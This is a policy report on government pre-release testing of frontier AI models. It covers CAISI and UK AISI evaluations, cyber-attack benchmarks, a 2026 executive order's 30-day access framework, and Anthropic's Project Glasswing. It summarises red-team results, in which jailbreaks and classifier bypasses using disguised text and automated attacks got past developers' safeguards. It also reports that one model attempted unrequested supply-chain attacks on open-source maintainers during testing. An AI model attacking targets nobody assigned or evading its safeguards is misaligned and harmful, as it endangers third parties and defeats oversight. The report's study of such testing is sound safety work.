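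Small differences in these scores mean little. On the American hacking challenges, Sonnet solved one fewer than the best comparison model. o1 solved 18 of the 40, including three in cryptography that no other model had solved, yet it did worse than the best comparison model on the British hacking test, perhaps partly because it had trouble with software tools. No model in the Sonnet round scored above 36 per cent on the British test, but one of those models scored 46 per cent when it was used as a comparison for o1, so the set-up had probably changed between rounds.

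Sonnet performed well below human experts on most sets of biology questions. But it sometimes outperformed them when CAISI gave it specialist software for biological research, which a test of the model alone would not have shown.

The clearest warning was that publicly available jailbreaks got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most of CAISI's attempts. UK AISI also routinely circumvented them. Anthropic received these findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024. Neither NIST nor Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, which confirms the joint testing, mentions a change to the model or the launch date as a result. NIST cautioned that a developer can have defences outside the model, and that the results could not establish the model's overall risk.

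The o1 test is not known to have changed anything either. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its safety report on the model but left out the results. The evaluators had found o1 roughly level with existing models, which gave OpenAI little reason to delay.

### Flaws that testers found in 2025

Most of the evidence that government testing improves products dates from 2025 and comes from the developers. In July, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software for its user. Early access had helped the testers understand how the system worked, but they attacked the version already released.

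The evaluators found two security flaws and at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to attackers. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, which worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it. The test made the product safer, but it took place after the launch and so could not have affected the launch date.

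UK AISI instead tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, starting in May 2025 and continuing through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It looked in particular for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on many different requests, and submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some reports led OpenAI to change its software, and others led it to correct how it enforced its policies. OpenAI also gave some of its filters further training. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to get through the complete system, and they set off so many warnings while developing an attack that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they finished. OpenAI did not say how long these fixes took or whether any delayed a launch.

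The government testers who worked with Anthropic concentrated on its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that look for attempts to jailbreak a model. They tested several versions before the company launched Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and continued testing afterwards. They got past the filters with misleading notes, disguised text and automatically refined attacks. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually. In one case, it decided that a patch would not be enough and restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. Anthropic did not say how long the repairs took or mention any change to a launch date.

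This description relies largely on what the companies chose to publish. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) endorses the two accounts but adds no details. Both companies had an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works, but they also admitted to serious failures in their products, which makes the accounts more believable. They did not report how many of the testers' findings they left unaddressed.

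UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025 and could still jailbreak every one. Jailbreaking a model took the testers 40 times longer than it had two years earlier, according to MLex (2025).

### UK AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI's 2026 tests are better documented than CAISI's. In April, UK AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, on the Anthropic model that had alarmed the White House. Some tests were short exercises in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

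The harder test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking control of all of it, which UK AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving as it approached that limit.

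The test network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Anthropic later supplied a newer version of the same model. UK AISI reported in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, luck could explain the difference, because two equally good versions would produce a gap this large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version and every other model had failed there, so the improvement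 was probably real. An evaluation can therefore go out of date when a developer updates a model, even if the model's name stays the same.

Another developer, OpenAI, quickly caught up. Its GPT-5.5 model finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts at first, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and in 3 of 10 in the results UK AISI published in May.

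These tests are not known to have changed Mythos Preview or its release. By the time UK AISI published them, Anthropic had already restricted the model because of its own findings. The results were more useful outside the company. UK AISI used them to urge organisations to install updates, control access to their systems and keep proper logs. It works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on such advice. UK AISI also began to build harder test networks with active defences.

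The test of GPT-6 Astra instead examined whether the model would attack targets that nobody had told it to attack. UK AISI used simulations to look for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that Astra attempted these attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Socket, a software security company, says in its post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the simulated targets were people who maintain open-source software.

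OpenAI had reached a more favourable conclusion in its launch safety report, which rated Astra better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. The company had run both models in a simulation based on more than 54,000 programming tasks from its own staff. According to Socket, Astra triggered 34 of the more serious warnings and Sol 73, but Astra triggered more warnings than Sol about searches for passwords and other credentials.

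Both results can be right, because a model may behave better than its predecessor in everyday programming and worse in a different kind of test. This is a good argument for outside testing, since anyone who saw only OpenAI's figures would have had reason to think the problem was shrinking.

UK AISI published its finding on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. There is no public evidence that the finding changed the model, its safeguards or the launch date, although OpenAI may have known about it earlier. The press reported the same day that OpenAI had decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI based that decision on its own tests.

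### How much of the testing is public

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Outsiders can examine its pre-release tests of two American models, Sonnet and o1, in full. For its tests of ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's classifiers, they have the companies' summaries but not the underlying data. CAISI has also published assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's and Kimi K3. Kimi K3, which it assessed jointly with UK AISI, trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability.

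CAISI does not say how many of its 40 evaluations took place before a launch, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the pre-release tests is public. If all 40 did, the two public ones would be at most 5 per cent. CAISI has since stopped publishing reports, so that share is unlikely to grow.

UK AISI publishes more, but selectively. It did not publish its biology findings from either joint test in 2024. There is a reasonable case for withholding them, since detailed results could show an attacker which model to use and for what. But outsiders then cannot check whether the testers found a serious danger or whether the developer dealt with it.

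### What government testers add and what developers gain

A developer knows its own model best and can spend more time on it than government evaluators can. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns on its biological safeguards alone. Private evaluators have specialist skills, and CAISI relies on some of them. It gets access to tests that are not public through research agreements with organisations such as METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks.

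Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of how hostile states attack networks or build weapons, and on the staff of the national laboratories. They can also compare unreleased models from competing companies under the same conditions, which no developer can do because its rivals would not hand over their models.

It is hard to judge how much classified knowledge contributes. Government testers found the failures that companies have described by using skills in computer security and machine learning, which good private testers also have. OpenAI credited CAISI's success with ChatGPT Agent to its combination of these skills. If classified intelligence has led testers to a danger that others would have missed, that finding is probably classified too.

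Developers benefit most obviously when a friendly expert finds a flaw before an attacker does. Anthropic also pays members of the public for reports of weaknesses and gets many of them, but it found that specialist teams were better at uncovering complex weaknesses. OpenAI added that stronger safeguards encourage people to adopt its products. CAISI keeps its results confidential, so a company can get this help without announcing its failures to customers.

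Testing mainly takes up the time of the engineers who prepare special versions of the model, explain the safeguards and repair what the testers find. There is no published account of a CAISI or UK AISI test delaying a launch. The agreements have therefore had little effect on release schedules, which matter most to developers, but the public record also contains no case in which testers found a danger serious enough to make a developer wait.

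## The voluntary 30-day access framework of June 2026

The published descriptions of CAISI's agreements give no timetable for testing. Executive Order 14409 at least sets a limit of 30 days on government access to the models that are best at hacking. Section 3 of the order describes the process in only about 300 words. It gave a group of officials led by the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to work out the details.

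### The steps in section 3

The officials first had to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and choose the level at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order tells them to "develop and maintain" this process. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, interprets this to mean that the benchmark will change as models improve. GPT-5.5 quickly caught up with Mythos Preview in UK AISI's tests, which suggests that a fixed threshold would soon cover almost every new model.

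A secret, changing threshold also makes planning harder, because a developer that starts training a model cannot know whether the finished version will be covered. Cooley contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which has public criteria for its risk categories.

After consulting other officials, the NSA director then decides whether a model has passed the threshold. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

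A designation does not oblige the developer to do anything. The NSA needs no permission to assess a model, but before release it normally has to get access from the developer.

The order sets no deadline for officials to answer a developer that asks whether its unfinished model is covered. Asking early gives the developer more time to plan, but the model may improve afterwards and cross the threshold. The order also leaves open whether a designation carries over to an updated version. UK AISI's tests of two versions of Mythos Preview suggest that officials should recheck a model after it is updated.

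The next step is government access. The order's requirements for this access cover confidentiality, security, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but it leaves the terms to the framework. The limits on use could matter a great deal, because a model that finds security flaws would be valuable to an agency that breaks into foreign networks.

These protections are also weaker than a contract because a standard clause in the order, as printed in the Federal Register, rules out any right enforceable in court against the government. A developer whose trade secrets leaked during a review would need a separate agreement or another law as grounds to sue the government.

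Section 3 ends with a clause that bars reading it as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. *Just Security* argued that the administration could not lawfully have used this order to create such a system, because the order invokes no statute that would allow it. The bar therefore did more to reassure companies than to limit the government. It applies only to section 3, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against Anthropic.

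### What the 30 days mean

JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) and Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) also mistakenly place the 30 days directly before a model's public launch. The 30 days come before the model's release to trusted partners, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) correctly states. They come directly before the public launch only if the developer skips the partner stage.

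Thirty days is also a maximum. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer ten days and still comply. It contains no pass mark and does not require developers to wait for approval before launching a model. Before the signing, Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that the order would put off the question of what to do if officials judged a model dangerous, and the final text leaves that question open.

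### From 90 days to 30

The administration first considered a much stricter policy. On 4 May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House was discussing a government review of new models, according to Bloomberg's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026). Officials had described some of their plans to executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, said that models with dangerous abilities should come out only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it, so the comparison implied a mandatory review.

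The idea did not last long. By 8 May, officials were working on a draft that did not require government approval, according to Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, played down Hassett's remarks inside the administration. The drafters then added the bar on mandatory licensing.

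The later May draft offered developers a voluntary framework with access for up to 90 days and contained the same bar on licensing, word for word. The draft leaked, and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. Some reports nevertheless describe it as mandatory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, for example, refers to "90-day mandatory testing". Officials had floated a mandatory review, but the text that Trump was due to sign did not include one.

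Companies began to receive details on 19 May. Some wanted a period much shorter than 90 days, such as 14 days, according to Gold and Holmes in *White House postpones executive order on AI*. One concern was commercial delay. Another was that 90 days of exclusive government access might prevent a developer from giving the model to allied countries for their own safety tests, as a technology industry source told Axios for *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).

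Trump was supposed to sign the order on the afternoon of 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, the White House's former lead official on AI, who still advised Trump, had called him that morning to object.

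Other influences on the decision are less clear. Axios reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the heads of xAI and Meta, also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk and Meta both said these conversations took place only after Trump had decided, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) gave another reason for the postponement: several chief executives could not attend.

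Wiles revived the order with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reported that executives at several of the largest AI companies helped their case by telling the administration that models would keep getting more powerful and that it could not put off an order forever. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks taking part by phone. Trump approved the new version that night because he felt enough of the industry supported a 30-day window, and he signed it the next day.

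The only important difference between section 3 of the leaked draft and section 3 of the signed order is the number of days. The final 30 days is much closer to the 14 that companies had asked for than to the original 90. None of the accounts explains why officials chose 30.

### Arguments for and against the window

Supporters of the order wanted the government to find and repair weaknesses before attackers could use a new model. Frazier and Rozenshtein, two law professors, also argued that the alternative to a modest process was no process, in which case the government would still seek access to new models, but privately and on terms that changed from case to case. If a model then caused a serious attack, the White House would have to write rules in a hurry and would probably overreact. They thought uncertainty could also slow business, because large companies might hesitate to use new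 models whose risks nobody had examined.

Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than 60 other conservatives had urged Trump to make testing mandatory. Within the administration, Wiles and Bessent took a middle position, according to TechCentral.ie, and favoured a framework in which companies would voluntarily show the government their new models before release.

Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating and that a federal review could slow them down and help China. He also feared that a voluntary review would one day become mandatory. Tech Policy Press reported a further argument from the president's circle of advisers, that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months anyway, so the government should strengthen American computer systems and leave American developers alone.

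But the six-month estimate also supports early access. If attackers will soon have equally capable models, defenders need to use the best American ones as early as possible. The order tries to do both. Much of its text concerns the defence of government networks and infrastructure, and its partner stage is meant to get new models to defenders first. The disagreement is over whether the government needs the model before those defenders do.

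The James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes the regulation, argued that CAISI could review models through its existing agreements if developers shared substantially new models a few weeks before launch. This would need no new legal authority. The institute warned that any official choke point would eventually become a political tool. Its alternative would take about as long as the 30-day window, so it mainly objects to the new review system and to who controls it.

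It is also unclear whether the government has enough staff to do the reviews. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that companies had recently released six models within three months. At that pace, if all the models were covered, officials would have about six to test at any one time with a 90-day review period, and about two with a 30-day limit. The shorter window makes the workload more realistic but gives testers less time with each model.

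Whether the order will lead to licensing is disputed. After the signing, Sacks praised it because it "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* agrees that the order rules out an "FDA for AI" but points out that it also creates a government test of when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* sees this as a reason to oppose the order. The order creates no licensing power, but it does make licensing easier to introduce if Congress later authorizes it.

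### How a review changes the release date

Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release plans should allow for the 30 days. The time they need to allow depends mostly on when the review starts.

Suppose a developer has a nearly finished model on 1 March. It plans 21 days of its own tests, followed by 14 days with trusted partners. Without a government review, the partners would get the model on 22 March and the public on 5 April. The table shows what happens if the government reviews the same model and finds nothing that needs repair.

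| Schedule | Government review | Partners get access | General release | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | None | 22 March | 5 April | None |
| 14 days, alongside the developer's tests | 1–14 March | 22 March | 5 April | None |
| 30 days, alongside the developer's tests | 1–30 March | 31 March | 14 April | 9 days |
| 30 days, starting two weeks into the tests | 15 March–13 April | 14 April | 28 April | 23 days |
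| 30 days, after the developer's tests | 22 March–20 April | 21 April | 5 May | 30 days |

The added delay is only the part of the review that continues after the developer has finished the work it had planned anyway. For a review that starts on the first day of the developer's tests:

Added delay = length of the review − length of the developer's remaining tests

A negative result means no delay. If the review starts later, the developer adds the days that passed before it began. In this example, the 14-day review the companies preferred would not have delayed the launch, while a full 90-day review alongside the tests would have delayed it by 69 days.

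Since 30 days is a maximum, the developer could also avoid the nine-day delay by offering the government only 21 days, but the government would then lose the last nine days of testing. A review avoids delaying the release only if it fits within the time the developer's own tests take, so a company that tests its models thoroughly can give the government more time without delaying its release.

A serious flaw found late in the review can lengthen the delay. Suppose the review runs alongside the developer's tests, and the government finds such a flaw on 28 March. The developer needs ten days to repair it and five to test the repair, so it finishes on 12 April. Partners get the model on 13 April and the public gets it on 27 April. The delay has grown from nine days to 22. If the government had found the same flaw on 5 March, the developer could have finished by 20 March, and the delay would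 have stayed at nine days.

If the review starts only after the developer's own tests, the same discovery on day 28 of the review would push general release to 18 May, 43 days later than planned. Reviewers can limit the delay by first running the tests most likely to reveal serious flaws and by reporting problems as they find them. If they reported only at the end of the window, the developer would face the longest possible delay or a strong temptation to launch without fixing the problem.

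The order also does not settle whether the government can check repairs that follow late findings. In the first example, the developer finishes testing its repair 43 days after the government received the model. The 30 days of access are over by then, so the government could check the repair only if the developer agreed to extend access or had a separate testing agreement with CAISI.

If the government starts its review early, it tests a version that may still change. The developer might improve the model's hacking skills or weaken a safeguard in the last week of work, and the review would miss it. Starting later gives more reliable results but causes a longer delay. The government could reduce this conflict by testing the model's capabilities early, once training is complete, and its safeguards later, when they are close to final.

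### What is known about the August framework

The White House announced on 3 August that officials had completed the framework by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The administration did not publish the document, so nearly everything known about its contents comes from people who attended briefings and spoke to reporters anonymously.

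On 4 August, government staff went through the framework at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Microsoft and several smaller companies also took part. It is uncertain what the companies committed to. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. Companies may have expressed support without signing anything.

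Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the most detailed account. Its sources said that the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two criteria. The order's threshold covers only hacking ability, and it is unclear whether "national security risks" is meant to include other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Many companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework.

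The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, but the framework excludes open ones. The framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. The exclusion leaves a considerable gap, because testing before release would be especially useful for open models. If someone discovers a danger after launch, a developer can withdraw a closed model or strengthen its filters, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

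Nolan pointed out that the exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. Including open models would have made little difference for the Chinese ones, since a Chinese company would be unlikely to volunteer for a review involving the NSA. It would have mattered more for American developers of open models. Some were unsure whether they could submit a model at all, and feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval.

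Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, rather than early versions. This makes the results more relevant to the product customers will use, but leaves less of the developer's own testing to run alongside the review. In the example above, it moves the developer's delay from nine days towards 30.

Axios also reported that employees would have limited access to a model during the review. The model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the restriction would reduce the risk of theft and of accidents inside the company. But staff without access could not finish their own tests during the 30 days, and the company would lose some of the benefit of having the model to itself before launch. It is not public how strict the limits are or whether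 they exempt safety testers.

Several agencies share the work of reviewing the models. The administration has not named the trusted partners, and Axios' sources did not know whether foreign governments could be among them. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration also had not disclosed when companies would start using the framework.

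There is no public confirmation that the NSA has designated any model as covered. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an open question. GPT-6 Astra is an obvious candidate because OpenAI rated it Critical for hacking, but OpenAI used its own scale, not the NSA's. The government saw OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber before their release, but the framework was not yet complete. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any developer has used the 30-day window, or how long a review takes in practice.

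## Who gets access before the public

Under Executive Order 14409, a covered frontier model is expected to go to trusted partners after the government's access window and before general sale. This staged release is a compromise that lets partners find and repair flaws in their software before attackers can use the same model to look for them, while giving the developer some users as it prepares the full launch. The amount of protection depends on how fast the partners work and how long they have the model to themselves.

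### When a head start helps

A partner has to find a flaw, confirm it is real, write a patch to fix it and get the patch installed. An organisation that runs its own software can do all of this itself. Anthropic says Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

Companies whose software runs on other people's machines need more time. Anthropic reported that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. At that rate, partners who received a model 14 days before the public would finish patching a flaw found on the first day only on launch day, and users would still have to install the patch. The real average may be longer, because a figure based on finished patches would leave out flaws still waiting for one.

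Installing a fix can take weeks more, so systems can still be open to attack a month after a warning. On 21 October 2026, Cisco warned of a severe flaw in its Expressway communications equipment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Cisco Expressway Flaw Exploited in Attacks* reported that attackers were exploiting it by 20 November and that CISA gave federal agencies until 23 November to install the fix. The case has no known connection to an AI model.

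Leaks can end a head start early. In October 2026, details of a bug called php2shell became public a day ahead of schedule. A researcher then published a reconstruction before a patch existed, and attempts to exploit the bug began before most administrators had heard of it, according to the security company Akamai, cited in Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Experts were still unsure how dangerous the bug was in practice. The rules on who may know about an unpatched flaw are not legally binding, and each new partner is another possible source of leaks.

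A head start also loses value once attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI had needed much less time, since its GPT-5.5 had completed one of UK AISI's simulated attacks by May. If a rival releases such a model without good safeguards, holding back the first model mostly keeps it from defenders.

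### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest documented case of early access for defenders. It began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations. Anthropic reported that by 22 May these organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

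Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired. It gave repair figures only for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows the high- and critical-severity flaws found in that scan.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security experts | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
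| Confirmed as high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

At the maintainers' request, Anthropic passed on 175 of the 530 reported flaws without checking them first. It had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws.

Maintainers had patched 14 per cent of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Across all severities, they had patched 97 of 1,596 flaws, or 6 per cent, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Anthropic pointed out that most of the 90 days it normally allows for repairs still remained, and that it had probably missed some patches released without an announcement. It also acknowledged that it was adding to the work of people who already had too much to do. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already receiving large numbers of poor bug reports written by AI. Some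 maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Companies repaired their own code much faster than open-source projects did. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product based on a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws. The difference suggests that open-source projects would benefit more from extra people to write and check patches than from a longer head start. Anthropic planned to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and distributing the patches.

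In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. However, attackers could exploit such details before the flaws are patched.

Schneier also rejected the claim that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. Mozilla's results suggest it does, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Anthropic acknowledged that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but claimed that Mythos Preview is better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at turning flaws into working attacks. If that is right, defenders could do much of the routine repair work with public models and would need early access mainly for the hardest flaws.

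On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to around 200. The new group included more suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their software could cause catastrophic harm, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

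Two hundred organisations is a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic expected would eventually need the most advanced tools. The choice of partners partly makes up for this, because a patch to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. Organisations with old or custom-built software that no partner maintains benefit less.

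### OpenAI's restrictions on cyber functions

OpenAI restricted only the strongest cybersecurity functions of GPT-6 Astra, whereas Anthropic had held back all of Mythos Preview. OpenAI planned to give Astra's first users access only a few days before paying ChatGPT customers, which was far too little time for most repairs. The trusted testers who received the restricted functions could have a longer head start, because it did not end when the public got the model.

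This approach costs the developer less, since it can sell the public version for office work and ordinary programming. But it relies on the safeguards that separate the public version from the restricted one. If a customer got past them, the testers' exclusive access would be worth little. In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. By September, OpenAI evidently judged that its own were good enough for a public launch.

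Anthropic also restricts functions in the models it sells to the public. Its Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use these models without some of the safeguards against hacking, for work such as testing a client's defences. Anthropic planned to expand the programme to let many more organisations use abilities like those of Mythos Preview for specific defensive tasks. Checking individual users can give more people access than choosing 200 partners, but the developer then has to verify many more identities and watch for stolen accounts.

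### The government's role in choosing partners

Anthropic selected the first Glasswing partners itself, whereas the order lets officials help developers choose partners. The Federal Register text gives "secure innovation" and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure as the purposes of the partners' early access. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* pointed out that the order doesn't define "trusted partners".

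A separate part of the order directs CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities and infrastructure operators get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Such organisations often have few engineers who could act on thousands of findings, so patches from their software suppliers would probably help many of them more than access to the model.

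Early access also has commercial value. A partner's staff learn to work with the new model before their competitors can. A software company that receives a strong model first can repair its product and tell customers that it is safer than a competitor's. Something similar happened in 2014 with Heartbleed, a severe flaw in software that encrypts internet traffic. According to Hackaday, a handful of companies learned of it early and advertised that they were already safe, while the makers of Linux systems were unprepared.

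The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned in its summary, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, that the government might ask partners for sensitive information and continuing cooperation in return. Some companies might therefore decline, but a company that was never considered doesn't get that choice and has no published standard it can use to challenge the decision.

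The Federation of American Scientists proposed in October 2026 that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the directors of the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be based on an organisation's function, so a company might qualify, for example, because it runs a large part of the power grid or maintains encryption software that thousands of others use. The Federation argues that nobody can properly assess an organisation's eligibility without explicit public criteria.

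Published criteria would also make political favouritism harder. The James Madison Institute warned that an official choke point would become a political tool. This warning applies especially to the choice of partners, because officials who favour one company give it an advantage over its competitors. The administration had already approved the first customers for GPT-5.6 one by one. There is no public evidence that it chose or rejected trusted partners for political reasons, but without published criteria or a list of partners, outsiders could not tell if it had.

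There is also a case for discretion. Officials may know from secret intelligence that a foreign state has broken into a company that otherwise looks suitable. A fixed standard could exclude a small group of volunteers whose software turns out to be essential, and a public list of partners would show spies and criminals where to look for an unreleased model. These are good reasons to keep the names secret and allow exceptions, but weaker reasons to keep the general criteria secret, since Anthropic described how it chose its 150 new partners without publishing a full list.

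### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

When many partners search for flaws at once, several may report the same one to the same overworked maintainer. The order therefore required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days to coordinate the searches, confirm the findings and help distribute patches. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The Treasury runs it with CISA and the Pentagon, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

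CISA released the software for the Gold Eagle clearinghouse in August. The software sorts incoming reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Qualifying reports then open a case in VINCE, an existing system where researchers and software makers handle flaws before they become public, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. A team of government and industry engineers is supposed to decide which flaws are most urgent and help fix them, a White House official said in Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the clearinghouse mainly coordinates repairs without ordering companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

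It is not clear whether the clearinghouse is working. The White House said at the launch that the clearinghouse was already receiving information about flaws and prioritizing patches, CyberScoop reported. There are no known public figures on how many reports it has handled since or how many repairs it has sped up.

For *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Cybersecurity Dive interviewed security experts a month after the launch. They doubted that the clearinghouse could handle much of the problem. Most researchers will still report a flaw directly to whoever maintains the software. Katie Moussouris, who heads the consultancy Luta Security, said the Carnegie Mellon University centre that handles VINCE's reports lacked the funding for the analysts it would need. Without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. She also warned that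 a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers, who could break into one database instead of a thousand separate projects.

The experts disagreed about whether the government should be involved at all. Alex Stamos, the security chief of an AI coding security company, said private firms were already doing the job well and that the government should restore CISA's staff. Others questioned the Treasury's role because it has less experience in this work and fewer relationships with researchers. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which may explain why the Treasury was chosen. Some critics work for companies that sell security services or run similar projects, so they have an interest in keeping the government's role small. But they also thought the government could help, because it knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting and can tell infrastructure operators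 which patches to install first or what to do if they cannot install one.

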